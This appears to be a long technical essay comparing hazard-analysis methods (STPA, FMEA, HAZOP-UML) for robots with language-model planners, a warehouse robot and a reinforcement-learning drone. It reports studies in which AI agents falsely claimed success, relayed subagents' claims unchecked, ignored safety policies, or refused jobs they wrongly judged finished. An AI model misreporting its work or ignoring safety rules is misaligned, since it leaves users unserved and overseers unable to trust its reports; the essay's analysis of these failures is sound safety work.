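The robot's tools checked their results and reported failures, so the models had accurate feedback about individual actions. But only the model itself judged whether the whole job had succeeded, and the system stored that judgment in long-term memory for later jobs, so a mistake could persist. Some models also refused to start a job because they treated it as already finished, which would leave a person waiting in bed without their meal.

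A second language model that reads the report may not catch such an error. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a study of software agents, found that models acting as judges took a confident closing message as evidence of success. On one set of tasks, agents designed to report when they had finished falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. This is another reason to count a step as done only when a sensor has confirmed it.

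### Ambiguous requests

Shaji and colleagues also gave the robot a request with an unstated limit. They asked it to put all the objects away on the shelf, and many of the models tried to include a large television. The simulator prevented the robot from picking up the television. In a real living room, the low-level controller would have to reject the command, or the television might fall.

Asking the user would resolve an ambiguous request, but a robot that asks about everything would be tiresome. *CATWAY* (2026) has a sensible definition for deciding when to ask. It counts a household request as ambiguous if at least two things in view fit the description and would lead to different actions, which excludes a choice between interchangeable plates. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) includes 41 ambiguous instructions among its 206 navigation tasks,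 such as "Go to the chair" when there are several chairs and the robot should ask which one.

Neither definition depends on what happens if the robot chooses wrongly. Going to the wrong chair is usually harmless, but a wrong guess about "Bring Dad his glass" could harm him if one glass contains water and the other contains denture cleaner. An STPA would separate these cases because only the second leads to a hazard. The robot could then use its best guess for most chairs and always ask about a glass whose contents it doesn't know.

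### Results on newer models

The strongest models in these tests are now about a year old. The most comparable results for current models come from other tests, so they don't show how much any of these scores has improved.

*LEASH* (2026) describes a safety layer for robots directed by a language model. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 11.23% of runs without the layer and in none with it. The share of runs that succeeded safely rose only from 78.99% to 80.80%, which suggests that most of the runs the layer made safe still didn't finish the task. In tests with a real robot, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and two other current models each completed 11 of 13 runs safely and caused no harm. This is encouraging, but a model with a true harm rate of 20% would still cause no harm in 13 runs about one time in 20.

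Newer models can also ignore safety instructions. In some simulated *LEASH* runs, Gemini 4 Argon appeared to ignore the safety policy. *ARC* (2026) reports a similar weakness in older models. In a Google DeepMind test that combined images, physics and the limits of a particular robot, every major model, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had a violation rate of at least 30%. These results support Doshi and colleagues' proposal to enforce rules with software outside the language model.

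*EmbodiSafety* (2026), which covers 16 models, also reports that models often judge a risk correctly but don't offer a feasible way to handle it. False reports of success remain a concern too. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subordinate agents without verifying them. A robot's planner could likewise pass on a low-level controller's report of "finished" without checking it.

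Refusing an openly harmful instruction is a different ability from carrying out an ordinary one safely. In *Inspect Robots* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials. A request to bring Mum her soup gives a model no reason to refuse, because the danger depends on how the robot carries it out.

### Choosing the hazards to test

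Someone must choose a hazard before a planning test can measure how often a model avoids it. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues chose six types of hazard. Farag and colleagues wrote rules for 41 causes of harm and acknowledge that rare ones may be missing. Zhang and colleagues drew on a wider range of sources, including household task collections, a database of social norms and injury records from US emergency departments. Pu and colleagues combined the same injury records with suggestions from a language model.

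Injury records are useful for finding familiar dangers, such as hot pans and sharp knives. They are less likely to include dangers that depend on how a robot works, such as an arm that lets go of a bowl because it registers a light touch as a firm hold. An analyst can find that danger by examining the "release grip" command before anyone is hurt.

The planning tests also cover only part of a UCA table. In DESPITE, danger arises when the robot performs an action in the wrong context, which corresponds to the "given" column. The test can represent some omissions indirectly, as with the unchecked salt, but it has no continuous time, so it can't show that a robot let go two seconds too late. CAPSafe executes each plan as a fixed sequence and SafetyALFRED uses scenes recorded in advance, so nobody can say "wait" halfway through. HomeSafe-Bench measures timing, but the model only observes and doesn't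 direct the robot.

STPA can supply the missing test cases. In the soup analysis, the planner must put the bowl on a table if Mum's profile records a weak grip or doesn't mention her grip. To test this, researchers could keep the request and the bedroom the same, vary only whether the profile records a weak grip, a normal grip or nothing about her grip, and count how often the planner chose to hand over the bowl in each version. They could also ask the model separately whether a handover would be safe, as in SafetyALFRED, to find out whether it had failed to recognise the danger or had recognised it and still chosen the handover.

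Testing for unsafe handovers takes many runs. If the planner makes no unsafe handover in 300 independent runs, researchers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1% for that scene and wording. They would need separate runs for a scene with a second bedroom, or for a resident who says "Give Mum her dinner".

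## A warehouse robot: learned perception and control below the planner

Most of the household planning tests assumed the robot's skills would work, and some gave the model an accurate description of the scene. A real robot needs other software to carry out the skills and describe the scene, and engineers increasingly train that software instead of writing it by hand. One network may turn sensor data into a record of where people and objects are, and another may turn a skill into movement. Negri's STPA of an Amazon warehouse robot covers learned perception, and *RL-STPA* covers learned movement.

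Negri's robot carries shelving pods or single items between storage and picking stations at up to 2 metres per second, around the clock and among workers. It has a forward-facing depth camera and a laser scanner that measures distances in every direction. A neural network combines their data into a "world state", which the path planner and motion controller use to steer. A human operator sets the robot's missions but gets only periodic logs as feedback.

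Negri's analysis assumes a baseline design with five gaps. The robot can't detect unfamiliar input, notice a gradual loss of accuracy, slow down in proportion to risk, show the operator how well perception is working, or guarantee that safety commands arrive. Negri proposes a "runtime safety supervisor" that fills all five. The analysis explains how these gaps could hurt someone, but it is weak evidence that STPA discovered them, because Negri assumed them from the start.

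### Losses, hazards and unsafe control actions

The three losses are injury to or death of a worker (L-1), damage to the warehouse or its equipment (L-2), and downtime (L-3).

| Hazard | Losses | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: The robot touches a worker or is very close to one | L-1 | Always stay further from people than the braking distance |
| H-2: The robot is moving at speed near people | L-1 | At most 1 m/s within 2 metres of a person, and 0.5 m/s within 1 metre |
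| H-3: The robot is in a restricted zone or can't move | L-1, L-2, L-3 | Stay out of restricted zones and remain able to move |

H-1 is too broad for a shared workplace, where the robot has to pass close to people to do its job. The constraint for H-1 is more useful, because a slow robot can safely come closer to people than a fast one.

The nine unsafe control actions, with Negri's numbering, are as follows.

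| UCA | Controller and command | Type | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Motion controller: stop | Withheld | A person is within braking distance, and the world state has a gap or the input is unfamiliar [H-1] |
| 2 | Motion controller: stop | Too late | A person is within braking distance, and an overloaded fleet has slowed perception to 150 milliseconds [H-1] |
| 3 | Motion controller: stop | Too long | Nobody is there, but perception has misclassified an object [H-3] |
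| 4 | Motion controller: resume | Too soon | A person is still 0.8 metres away, but perception's confidence has recovered [H-2] |
| 5 | Motion controller: slow down | Withheld | A person is within 2 metres, and the controller has no rule linking speed to distance [H-2] |
| 6 | Motion controller: slow down | Wrong timing or order | A person is within 2 metres, and the robot slows only to 1.5 m/s [H-2] |
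| 7 | Path planner: reroute | Withheld | The path enters a restricted zone, and the map is out of date [H-3] |
| 8 | Perception: world state update | Too late | The robot's estimate of its position is wrong by more than 0.2 metres [H-1] |
| 9 | Perception: world state update | Given | The input is unfamiliar, and perception gives a wrong answer with high confidence [H-1] |

Many of these contexts include a cause, which Leveson and Thomas advise against. If an analyst turns UCA-1 into a constraint by reversing it as written, the result is a rule about stopping when the input is unfamiliar. But the robot must stop for a person within braking distance whatever the state of its input. UCA-6 should also be moved to the "given" category, because slowing to the wrong speed is a command of the wrong strength.

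### Nine ways it could happen

Negri selects nine causal scenarios, which correspond to STPA's loss scenarios.

| Scenario | What happens | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Passing robot | Another robot blocks the laser scanner for 67 milliseconds, and a person enters the blind spot | UCA-1 |
| Yellow vests | Workers wear clothing that the training data didn't cover | UCA-1, UCA-9 |
| Fading scanner | The laser signal weakens, and accuracy falls without an alarm | UCA-1, UCA-9 |
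| New lighting | Bluer light cuts accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months | UCA-1, UCA-9 |
| Growing fleet | Fifty robots share a system designed for 20, and the delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds | UCA-2 |
| Crowded scene | Fifteen people and eight robots push the total delay to 116 milliseconds | UCA-2 |
| Lost stop | Radio interference blocks an emergency stop, and the robot has no way to register the loss | UCA-7 |
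| Moved pallets | Someone moves a stack that the robot uses to find its position | UCA-8 |
| Drifting sensor | The robot's motion sensor drifts during a four-hour period and no longer agrees with the laser scanner | UCA-8 |

Six of the nine scenarios involve no faulty part or lost signal. The scenario in which the robot never receives the operator's stop command is oddly linked to UCA-7, which is about a missing reroute command. In standard STPA, this scenario would not need to be linked to a UCA, because the operator gave the right command.

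In one scenario, a worker in a yellow vest steps in front of the robot. The scanner and camera work, and the perception network runs as trained, but its training data included no one dressed this way, so it classifies the worker as something else with high confidence. The motion controller receives a world state with no person in it and doesn't stop the robot.

Adding yellow vests to the training data would fix this case but not the next unfamiliar garment. A better safeguard would stop the robot for any solid object in its path, however the network classifies it. The baseline already has a simple proximity check, which should detect the worker if it uses raw laser distances. If it uses the world state instead, it will repeat the network's error.

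Negri's supervisor must instead slow the robot to 0.5 metres per second within two seconds of detecting unfamiliar input. This may take too long, because a robot that brakes evenly from 2 metres per second over those two seconds travels 2.5 metres, and the speed limit near people begins at 2 metres. The supervisor also has to recognise the vest as unfamiliar even though the network's confidence is high.

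In the crowded scene, the software detects everyone correctly, but tracking 15 people and eight robots slows every stage. Each stage still stays within its own time limit. Suppose the limits are 60 milliseconds for perception, 40 for path planning and 20 for motion control. The stages could take 58, 39 and 19 milliseconds, a total of 116, and an engineer who tested them one at a time would pass all three.

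The distance a robot needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a),

where v is its speed, t is the delay before it brakes and a is its deceleration. At 2 metres per second, a delay of 116 milliseconds adds 23.2 centimetres, compared with 20 centimetres for the 100 milliseconds that Negri sets as a target. The extra 3 centimetres would matter only if the designers had left almost no margin, so the growing fleet, with a delay of 180 milliseconds, is the more worrying case.

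Negri's scenario list describes the crowded scene as a violation of the restricted-zone constraint. The braking-distance constraint fits much better, and Negri's traceability table also links the scene to it.

### Is a "world state update" a control action?

Negri considers two of the unsafe control actions, UCA-8 and UCA-9, hard to capture with FMEA. Both concern perception's world state update, which may not be a control action.

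For Leveson and Thomas, a controller makes decisions to achieve a goal and has the authority to direct whatever is below it. A signal can make another component respond without being a command, as when a high temperature reading causes a controller to turn on a fan. Perception reports where people are and the motion controller decides whether to stop, so perception's update is feedback, or at most information passed between components at the same level.

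On this reading, the analysis has seven UCAs, and the other two entries are causes. The yellow vests become a cause of UCA-1, in which the motion controller does not provide "stop", and Negri's table already links them to it. The analysis still covers the same dangers, because analysts examine false and late feedback in the next step. Leveson and Thomas similarly say that mislabelled arrows usually have little effect on the results.

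Negri's choice also has a precedent. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) studied a planned flight test of a neural-network autopilot and defined UCAs as unsafe "control actions or feedback". Checking each report against the four UCA types takes longer but gives the perception team its own list of UCAs. The risk is that the team tries to make the reports perfect and nobody asks what the motion controller should do when a report is wrong.

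The FMEA claim is weak in either case. Negri doesn't present an FMEA of the same robot, and UCA-8 and UCA-9 may be among the easiest of the nine to find with one. A team that listed the perception software as a part would ask how its output could be wrong, and "gives the wrong position" and "labels a person as an object" are obvious answers. The team would be more likely to miss the reason, since a network trained without images of yellow vests has not failed in the usual sense. The crowded scene is a better example for Negri's argument because every part meets its specification. So is UCA-5, where the motion controller has no rule for slowing down near people.

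### Targets without results

The analysis ends in eight safety requirements.

| Requirement | Target |
|---|---|
| SR-1: Stop promptly for a person within braking distance | Within 100 milliseconds of detection in 95% of cases, and never over 150 |
| SR-2: Detect hazards | At least 98% of 50,000 scenarios |
| SR-3: Slow down when input is unfamiliar or perception degrades | To 0.5 m/s or less within two seconds |
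| SR-4: Keep detecting people if one type of sensor fails | At least 99% of such scenarios |
| SR-5: Intervene effectively without creating new hazards | At least 95% effective, with new hazards in under 2% |
| SR-6: Deliver safety commands reliably | All within 50 milliseconds, with up to three retries |
| SR-7: Keep track of the robot's position and speed | Position error under 0.2 metres in 99% of cases |
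| SR-8: Show safety measurements to the operator in real time | Investigation within 24 hours if one worsens by over 5% |

SR-1 doesn't prevent the crowded-scene scenario that helped motivate it. It measures time from when the robot detects a person, so it doesn't count any delay before detection. The target also allows 5% of stops to take between 100 and 150 milliseconds, and those stops are likely to be in crowds, where people are most at risk. The requirement would be much stronger if it measured time from when a person came into the sensors' range and applied separately to crowded scenes.

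Negri says the baseline already meets SR-1 and SR-2, which is hard to reconcile with scenarios in which it takes 180 milliseconds or drops to 91.7% accuracy. SR-2 also allows up to 1,000 missed hazards in 50,000 scenarios, and it covers yellow vests only if the scenarios include them.

Negri concludes that the new design satisfies all eight requirements and that preliminary validation shows it is feasible. But in March 2026 the analysis, design and simulation were still in progress, and Amazon had not yet scheduled the 30-day pilot with ten robots or the six-month trial with 120. The percentages are targets, and "satisfies" can mean only that the design includes a feature for each requirement.

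Even a field trial with no injuries would leave the safety of a large fleet uncertain. If 120 robots ran continuously for six months, they would accumulate about 520,000 hours. With no injuries in that time, we could be 95% confident that the injury rate was below about one per 170,000 hours. Negri is concerned with fleets of more than a million robots, and a million robots running continuously at that upper limit would injure about 140 people a day. The trial would therefore need to count near misses as well as injuries.

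### When the motion controller is trained too

Negri's motion controller uses conventional control methods, so an analyst can read its rules. *RL-STPA* is for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a network to increase the numerical reward its actions receive in simulation. The trained network, called a policy, turns sensor readings directly into movement. Like a vision-language-action model, it has no separate commands to put in a diagram.

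| STPA step | With a trained policy |
|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | No change |
| Control structure | Divide the task into phases and test the policy in each |
| Unsafe control actions | Apply the four types to what the policy does in a phase, such as avoiding an obstacle |
| Loss scenarios | Add noise, delay, wind or new obstacles to the simulation and record when the policy fails |
| Safety requirements | Restrict where the robot may operate, or change the training and repeat the analysis |

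The policy learns the whole task at once, and only the testing is split into phases. The researchers trained a simulated drone to deliver a package in a forest while staying at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. They divided the flight into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, but report results only for obstacle avoidance.

To score that phase alone, they used a penalty based on the distance to the nearest obstacle:

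penalty = −5 · (d_thresh − d_lidar) / d_thresh,

where d_thresh is the minimum separation and d_lidar is the distance that the laser sensor measures. With a threshold of 0.25 metres, passing a tree at 0.1 metres scores −3.

In the four UCAs, the drone fails to avoid an obstacle, swerves when there is none, reacts too late, or reacts too weakly. In still air, the drone got past a single tree in all 20 flights. Its success rate was 95% in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%. The researchers attribute most of the failures to reactions of the wrong strength.

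They conclude that the drone is safe in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second if the obstacles resemble those in training. Their own constraints don't support this, because the drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree even in still air. In their analysis, that is a hazard whether or not the drone crashes. Twenty successes are also compatible with a true failure rate of almost 14%.

The paper leaves out the results of retraining, but some of the same researchers had already presented one result. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025) reports that practice in wind raised the success rate from 55% to 95%, which shows the value of feeding the analysis back into training. However, the slides give no figure for separation after retraining, and they describe the drone as keeping its distance in still air, which contradicts the later paper.

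Retraining also produces a different controller, so the team has to repeat the tests that the old one passed. *From Silos to Systems* includes an STPA of an insulin pump controlled by reinforcement learning and identifies retraining and updates as a separate source of loss scenarios, because a system's behaviour can change faster than its safeguards.

### Safeguards around a black box

Senczyszyn and colleagues argue that ordinary STPA is not sufficient for reinforcement learning. But Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, used it before test flights of a large uncrewed aircraft flown by neural networks. They assumed that a network could do anything at any time and asked whether the people and software around it could handle whatever it did.

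They found three weaknesses. Software limited the size of each command but didn't prevent dangerous combinations of commands, or a series of commands that made the aircraft swing more and more widely. The limits that triggered automatic shutdown were hard to change, so testers couldn't try the shutdown without approaching the real limits. And the remote pilot had no direct sign of whether the network was in control, because "autonomy mode" could be on when the network wasn't in control.

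A designer learns little from this approach about when the network will fail, which *RL-STPA*'s tests are meant to find out. But those tests leave out the pilot and the shutdown system, where Bowers and Thomas found their problems. A home robot with a trained arm controller needs both methods. Limits on speed and force, for example, wouldn't stop the arm from making a series of small, permitted movements that slosh soup out of a bowl.

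Hobbs and colleagues describe a more flexible safeguard, a filter that changes the network's command as little as possible:

u_act = argmin ‖u_des − u‖², subject to BC_i(x, u) ≥ 0 for every i.

Here u_des is the command the network outputs, u_act is the one the aircraft receives, x is the aircraft's state, and each BC_i is a safety condition, such as keeping away from another aircraft. The filter can account for combinations that simple limits miss. But it depends on x being correct, so if perception doesn't detect a person, the filter will let the robot drive into them.

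### From the warehouse to the bedroom

A warehouse operator can adapt the building to the robot. ISO's (2023) standard for driverless industrial trucks, which Negri aims to meet, treats the condition of the operating zone as important to safety and specifies how to prepare it. The 2020 edition, listed by ANSI, the US standards body, sets no requirements for the extra hazards of public zones and refers to ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots. The current edition of ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers users of any age or ability.

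Nobody prepares a home for a robot the way a warehouse is prepared. Moved pallets are unusual in Negri's analysis, but people move chairs at home every day. An error of 0.2 metres may be acceptable in a warehouse aisle, but it could put a bowl past the edge of a bed table. The lighting in Negri's analysis changes over three months, while a bedroom goes from daylight to a bedside lamp every evening. At home, the equivalent of the yellow vest might be someone under a blanket, a child in a costume or a person lying on the floor.

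The hazards also change in a home. Under Negri's H-1, contact with a person is something to prevent, but a robot can't help someone dress without touching them. That robot's safety constraint would have to limit the force and specify where and when contact is acceptable. A proximity stop that triggers regardless of what is nearby would protect the worker in the vest, but it would also prevent a home robot from handing anything to a person.

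SR-8 relies on an operator who watches safety measurements and investigates within a day. A resident is unlikely to do either, and may not know what a 5% fall in detection means. The manufacturer could monitor the robot remotely, but that might involve sending images from someone's bedroom. A resident also can't be expected to check whether conditions are within the robot's operating limits, which would be like the drone's limit on wind. The robot would have to measure whether the room was too dark or too cluttered and, if it was, refuse the task safely.

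Engineers could test a trained handover in phases, separating reaching, presenting the bowl, releasing it and withdrawing, and vary the bowl's weight, the pull of the person's hand and the delay in the force readings. A person with a weak grip who changes their mind is harder to simulate than wind, so the results would depend heavily on how well the simulated person matched a real one.

If a language-model planner and the motion controller use the same world state, neither will detect a person missing from it. The planner may send the robot across the room because the floor is listed as clear, and the motion controller won't stop for the person. Asking the planner to check its plan again wouldn't help, because it would use the same world state. At least one safeguard has to use a separate source, such as a bumper or a distance sensor that bypasses the network.

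## Which unsafe control actions component-based methods miss

Negri claimed that FMEA would struggle with the warehouse robot but did not include an FMEA to test this. The soup robot is simple enough to analyse with both STPA and FMEA. It already has an STPA table, and the table below is a short FMEA of five of its parts.

| Part | Failure mode | Effect on the errand |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper | Worn pads lose their hold | The bowl slips, possibly above Mum [H-1] |
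| Gripper | Jams shut | Mum can't take her meal [H-4] |
| Force sensor | Reads too high | The grip opens before anyone is holding the bowl [H-1] |
| Force sensor | Sticks at zero | The arm keeps pressing on Mum [H-3] |
| Hob switch | Sticks on | The hob stays hot after an "off" command [H-2] |
| Hob switch | Sticks off | The soup stays cold |
| Speech recogniser | Misses a word | A spoken "stop" has no effect [H-1, H-3] |
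| Speech recogniser | Reports the wrong word | The robot does something nobody asked for |
| Planner | Produces no output | The robot stands still, perhaps with the hob on [H-2, H-4] |
| Planner | Produces a wrong plan | Almost anything |

### Sorting the findings

| Found by | Findings |
|---|---|
| Both | The hob stays on in an empty kitchen; the arm keeps pressing on Mum; the grip opens when she isn't carrying the bowl |
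| STPA only | "Wait" sits in a queue; an accurate sensor reading makes a light touch count as a firm hold; a protective stop freezes a tilted bowl; the resident says yes before Mum has sat up; the planner has no command for putting the bowl down |
| FMEA only | The gripper pads wear out; the hob switch sticks on while the setting reads "off"; the hob won't heat |

The early opening of the grip is in two groups because FMEA and STPA trace it to different causes. In the FMEA, the sensor reads too high, so an engineer might add a second sensor and compare the two. In the STPA scenario, the sensor is accurate, so a second one would give the same reading and the bowl would still fall. An FMEA can therefore identify an unsafe control action and still lead engineers to fix only one of its causes.

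In the STPA-only group, every part does what its designers intended, and the resident isn't on the parts list. An analyst could add the resident, with "confirms too early" as a failure mode, but nobody had told the resident when to confirm, so there was no correct behaviour to deviate from.

The FMEA-only group exists partly because the STPA was incomplete. A full STPA should find the worn pads and the stuck switch in its last step, but the worked analysis followed up only three entries in its table and didn't get to them. An FMEA makes this kind of omission less likely because it goes through the parts one by one. The cold hob is in the group because it matters in the STPA only if Mum goes without a meal, whereas an FMEA lists it anyway.

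A fault tree would add combinations of failures. Starting from "scalding soup spills on Mum", an analyst could connect "the recogniser misses 'stop'" and "the resident can't reach the button" with an AND. The analyst could also add "Mum touches the bowl without lifting it", but would have to think of it without help from the method. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, points out that fault tree analysis has no procedure for finding such events. One example is a fault tree for an aircraft collision-avoidance system that leaves out the case where the air traffic controller doesn't notice an alert.

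### Does "wrong plan" close the gap?

The last row of the FMEA, a wrong plan, is too general to replace the STPA-only group. Almost any bad outcome could be blamed on a wrong plan, but the row would then give the cause as the language model choosing badly and the remedy as a better model or more testing. An engineer couldn't build anything from that, whereas constraint C-2 specifies when the grip may open.

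The analyst could split "wrong plan" into more specific, useful failure modes, such as "hands a full bowl to someone with a weak grip", but only after working out the context in which the handover is dangerous. Finding that context is the hard part of the STPA table, and FMEA doesn't help with it.

The label also fits only one of the three scenarios, the handover to someone with a weak grip. That plan was wrong, but the planner had no record of the weak grip and no "put down" skill, and replacing the language model would supply neither. When "wait" is stuck in the queue, the plan was reasonable when the planner made it, and Mum slid down her pillows afterwards. When the protective stop freezes the bowl in place, the low-level controller acts without the planner.

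Thomas describes the same problem with ordinary software. Analysts often leave software errors out of a fault tree or put them in a box labelled "software failure" that they don't break down further, but Thomas argues that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements. A language model is a harder case because nobody wrote its plans line by line. To call one of its plans a failure, an analyst still has to say what the right plan would have been.

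A "wrong plan" row records that the planner can fail but doesn't identify which actions would be unsafe. The row can still be useful as a reminder to protect against whatever the planner outputs, much as Bowers and Thomas assumed that an aircraft's neural networks might do anything. Engineers could then limit force and speed below the planner, but those limits would not stop the robot from gently handing a bowl to someone who can't hold it.

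### "Unexpected movement" in a factory

Peper (2017), in *Systems Thinking Applied to Automation and Workplace Safety*, describes two assessments of a process that an aerospace manufacturer was introducing. In this process, automated vehicles moved large parts and robots worked on them. One team used the task-based method recommended by the robotics industry, and another used STPA a few months later. Peper sees elements of both FMEA and fault trees in the task-based method, though it isn't FMEA itself.

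The first team listed 500 hazards across 53 tasks and gave "unexpected movement" as the cause more than 70 times. One of its remedies was to stand clear of the movement, but people will find it difficult to avoid a movement they don't expect.

The STPA team asked why a vehicle might run into someone. In one scenario, workers switched off the safety scanners to keep up with production. The vehicle could still drive, and the next operator would have no sign that the scanners were off. In another, the vehicle met an obstacle outside the scanners' view. The drive controller received no information about force from the motors, so the vehicle would keep pushing until the operator changed the command. Both scenarios involve missing feedback, as does the soup robot's lack of a thermometer. The team discussed adding a warning light or sound for the first and force feedback for the second.

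Peper also compared the types of remedy.

| Type of remedy | Task-based method | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Design the hazard out | 4% | 14% |
| Engineering controls, such as guards and interlocks | 34% | 57% |
| Administrative controls, such as training and warnings | 62% | 29% |

This is weaker evidence for STPA than it appears. For the task-based method, Peper classified every remedy for every hazard, and so could count "training and procedures" many times. The STPA figures cover recommended changes to the whole system, which would repeat less.

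The comparison of effort is also uncertain. Peper estimates about 1,000 person-hours for the task-based assessment and 300 for STPA. But the thesis describes about 12 people meeting for three eight-hour days for the task-based assessment, after which two people finished it in two more days. That is roughly 320 person-hours, so preparation would have to account for the rest of the 1,000.

Leveson was one of the thesis supervisors, and several of the quality criteria match the aims of STPA, such as explaining why people acted as they did. The scanner and motor examples are more convincing than the scores because anyone can check whether the original design had those gaps.

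### Comparisons with FMEA itself

Delgado Bellamy and colleagues used SHARD and STPA on different halves of the dressing task, so their totals can't show which unsafe control actions component-based methods miss. Two other studies applied both FMEA and STPA to the same systems.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees using 21 students with some background in embedded software, 16 of them on master's courses. The students were assigned at random to three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students had two hours of training in each method and up to two hours for each analysis, and each group then agreed on a list of software safety requirements.

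The researchers measured "recall", which they defined as

recall(x) = requirements found with method x / requirements found with all methods.

They measured coverage in the same way, but counted types of requirement, such as those about missing input or missing feedback.

| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 44.3% | 32.6% | 23.1% |
| Coverage | 70.0% | 63.3% | 40.0% |
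| Time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

STPA produced the longest lists and took the most time, and both differences were statistically significant. The students rated STPA more applicable than FMEA to software, but found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand.

However, the recall figures can't show what FMEA missed. The three percentages add up to exactly 100, but they would add up to more if two methods had found the same requirement and the researchers had counted it once in the total. Either no two methods found the same requirement, which is hard to believe for three analyses of a train door, or the researchers counted duplicates separately, in which case recall measures only the relative length of each list.

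STPA's lead over FMEA is small on coverage, which is the measure closer to the question. The researchers also took part of their classification of types from Leveson's work, which may have favoured STPA. Each group submitted one list per task, so there are only three lists for each method. The study is reasonable evidence that beginners write more requirements with STPA, but weak evidence that FMEA can't produce those requirements.

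*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) matches the two methods' findings one by one for a car system that warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher had already found 22 hazards in it with STPA. A colleague with 20 years of industry experience then applied FMEA, including to the software, and found 21. The researchers concluded that the two methods gave similar results.

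The paper's diagram shows 13 hazards found by both STPA and FMEA, nine found only by STPA and eight found only by FMEA, but its detailed table lists 11 found only by STPA. The numbers differ because two STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA hazards, so the overlap is 11 hazards in the STPA list and 13 in the FMEA list.

Some of the hazards listed as unique to one method also resemble hazards found by the other. The FMEA includes a radar and camera that give wrong information, and the STPA includes wrong input from the object detection system, but the researchers treated these as separate findings. The overlap between the methods is probably larger than either count.

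Two of the hazards that only FMEA found complicate the sorting of the soup errand. In both, the car fails to switch between automatic and manual braking because of a software defect in handling "events or queues". An experienced analyst who treats each software function as a part might therefore ask about the soup robot's queue too. But the soup robot's queue, unlike the defective one in the FMEA entry, works as designed, so the analyst would have to notice that the design is wrong for a handover.

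Sulaman and colleagues found that STPA gave more detailed causes than FMEA, including delayed communication. The soup errand is similar, in that both methods find the same command but FMEA gives only some of the reasons for it. Neither method found a hazard due to human error, which the researchers suggest is because the car system involves little human input. A home robot's user gives orders, answers questions and takes hold of things, so the two methods might differ more for a home robot.

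### HAZOP-style methods find timing problems too

STPA improves most easily on FMEA and fault trees. HAZOP is harder to improve on because its guide words already prompt analysts to ask what happens when something works but comes too early or in the wrong order. For example, the mammography team found the danger of an unsettled posture with both STPA and SHARD, a method based on HAZOP.

Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, adapts HAZOP to robots that work with people. The method uses three kinds of diagram from the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for designing software:

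- a use case describes a task and the conditions that must hold before, during and after it
- a sequence diagram shows the messages and physical contacts between the person and the robot, in order
- a state machine shows the robot's modes and what makes it switch between them

The analyst applies guide words to every condition, message and change of mode. These guide words are more detailed than SHARD's five and can lead the analyst to all three numbered scenarios in the soup errand.

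| Scenario | Where the analyst looks | Guide word and meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" sits in a queue | Timing of the "wait" message | Later: the message comes later than intended |
| A light touch counts as a firm hold | Condition for opening the grip | Other than: the robot treats the condition as true when it is false |
| A protective stop freezes a tilted bowl | Condition for switching to "stopped" | As well as: the condition is true, but so is something unexpected |

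The third row is the most impressive. The force is above the limit, so the condition for stopping is true, and the guide word prompts the analyst to ask what else might be true at that moment, such as the bowl being tilted. This test benefits from hindsight because it starts from scenarios that STPA had already found, but someone using HAZOP-UML could plausibly have found them first.

Guiochet's evidence comes from three robot projects. For a motorised walking frame that helps elderly patients stand, walk and sit down, HAZOP-UML found every hazard that a workshop of experts had identified, plus some new ones, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff in an emergency. For a mobile robot with an arm, the analyst considered 1,397 deviations in the sequence diagrams and could make sense of 589. About a quarter of those came from guide words for timing or order. Each study took one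 analyst less than half a month.

STPA still has two advantages over HAZOP-UML for a robot with a language-model planner. First, it separates the controllers, whereas Guiochet recommends drawing the robot as a single system, without its internal parts. On such a diagram, an analyst could find the frozen, tilted bowl but wouldn't see that the planner had recorded the soup as hot while the low-level controller had no such information. Second, Guiochet describes STPA as concerned with chains of cause and effect, while HAZOP-UML aims only to find hazards.

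The second advantage is that engineers can start an STPA from a command without knowing the errand. HAZOP-UML needs a diagram of each sequence, but the planner makes up its sequences as people ask for things. Engineers could avoid much of this problem by drawing one diagram per skill, such as "hand over", but they would miss dangers that come from the order of the skills unless they drew those combinations too.

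Guiochet objects that STPA doesn't model scenarios and that treating users as "controllers" is unclear when describing how people and robots interact. The second objection has some merit in Mum's case, since she isn't a controller in the soup analysis but would have had her own line in a sequence diagram.

*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* compares STPA with Functional Hazard Analysis, which examines what a system's functions do rather than starting from its parts. It concludes that STPA is the better choice for systems made up of several interacting, software-heavy systems.

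FMEA and fault trees therefore mainly miss unsafe control actions that occur while every part meets its specification. A HAZOP team with good guide words could find most of these actions in the soup errand. The missing "put down" command is harder to find with either kind of method, because a list of parts or messages contains only what the designers included.

### Rates, rankings and completeness

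STPA doesn't produce failure rates or probabilities. To estimate how often worn pads will make the gripper drop a bowl, a manufacturer needs test data and a method that can use them, such as a fault tree.

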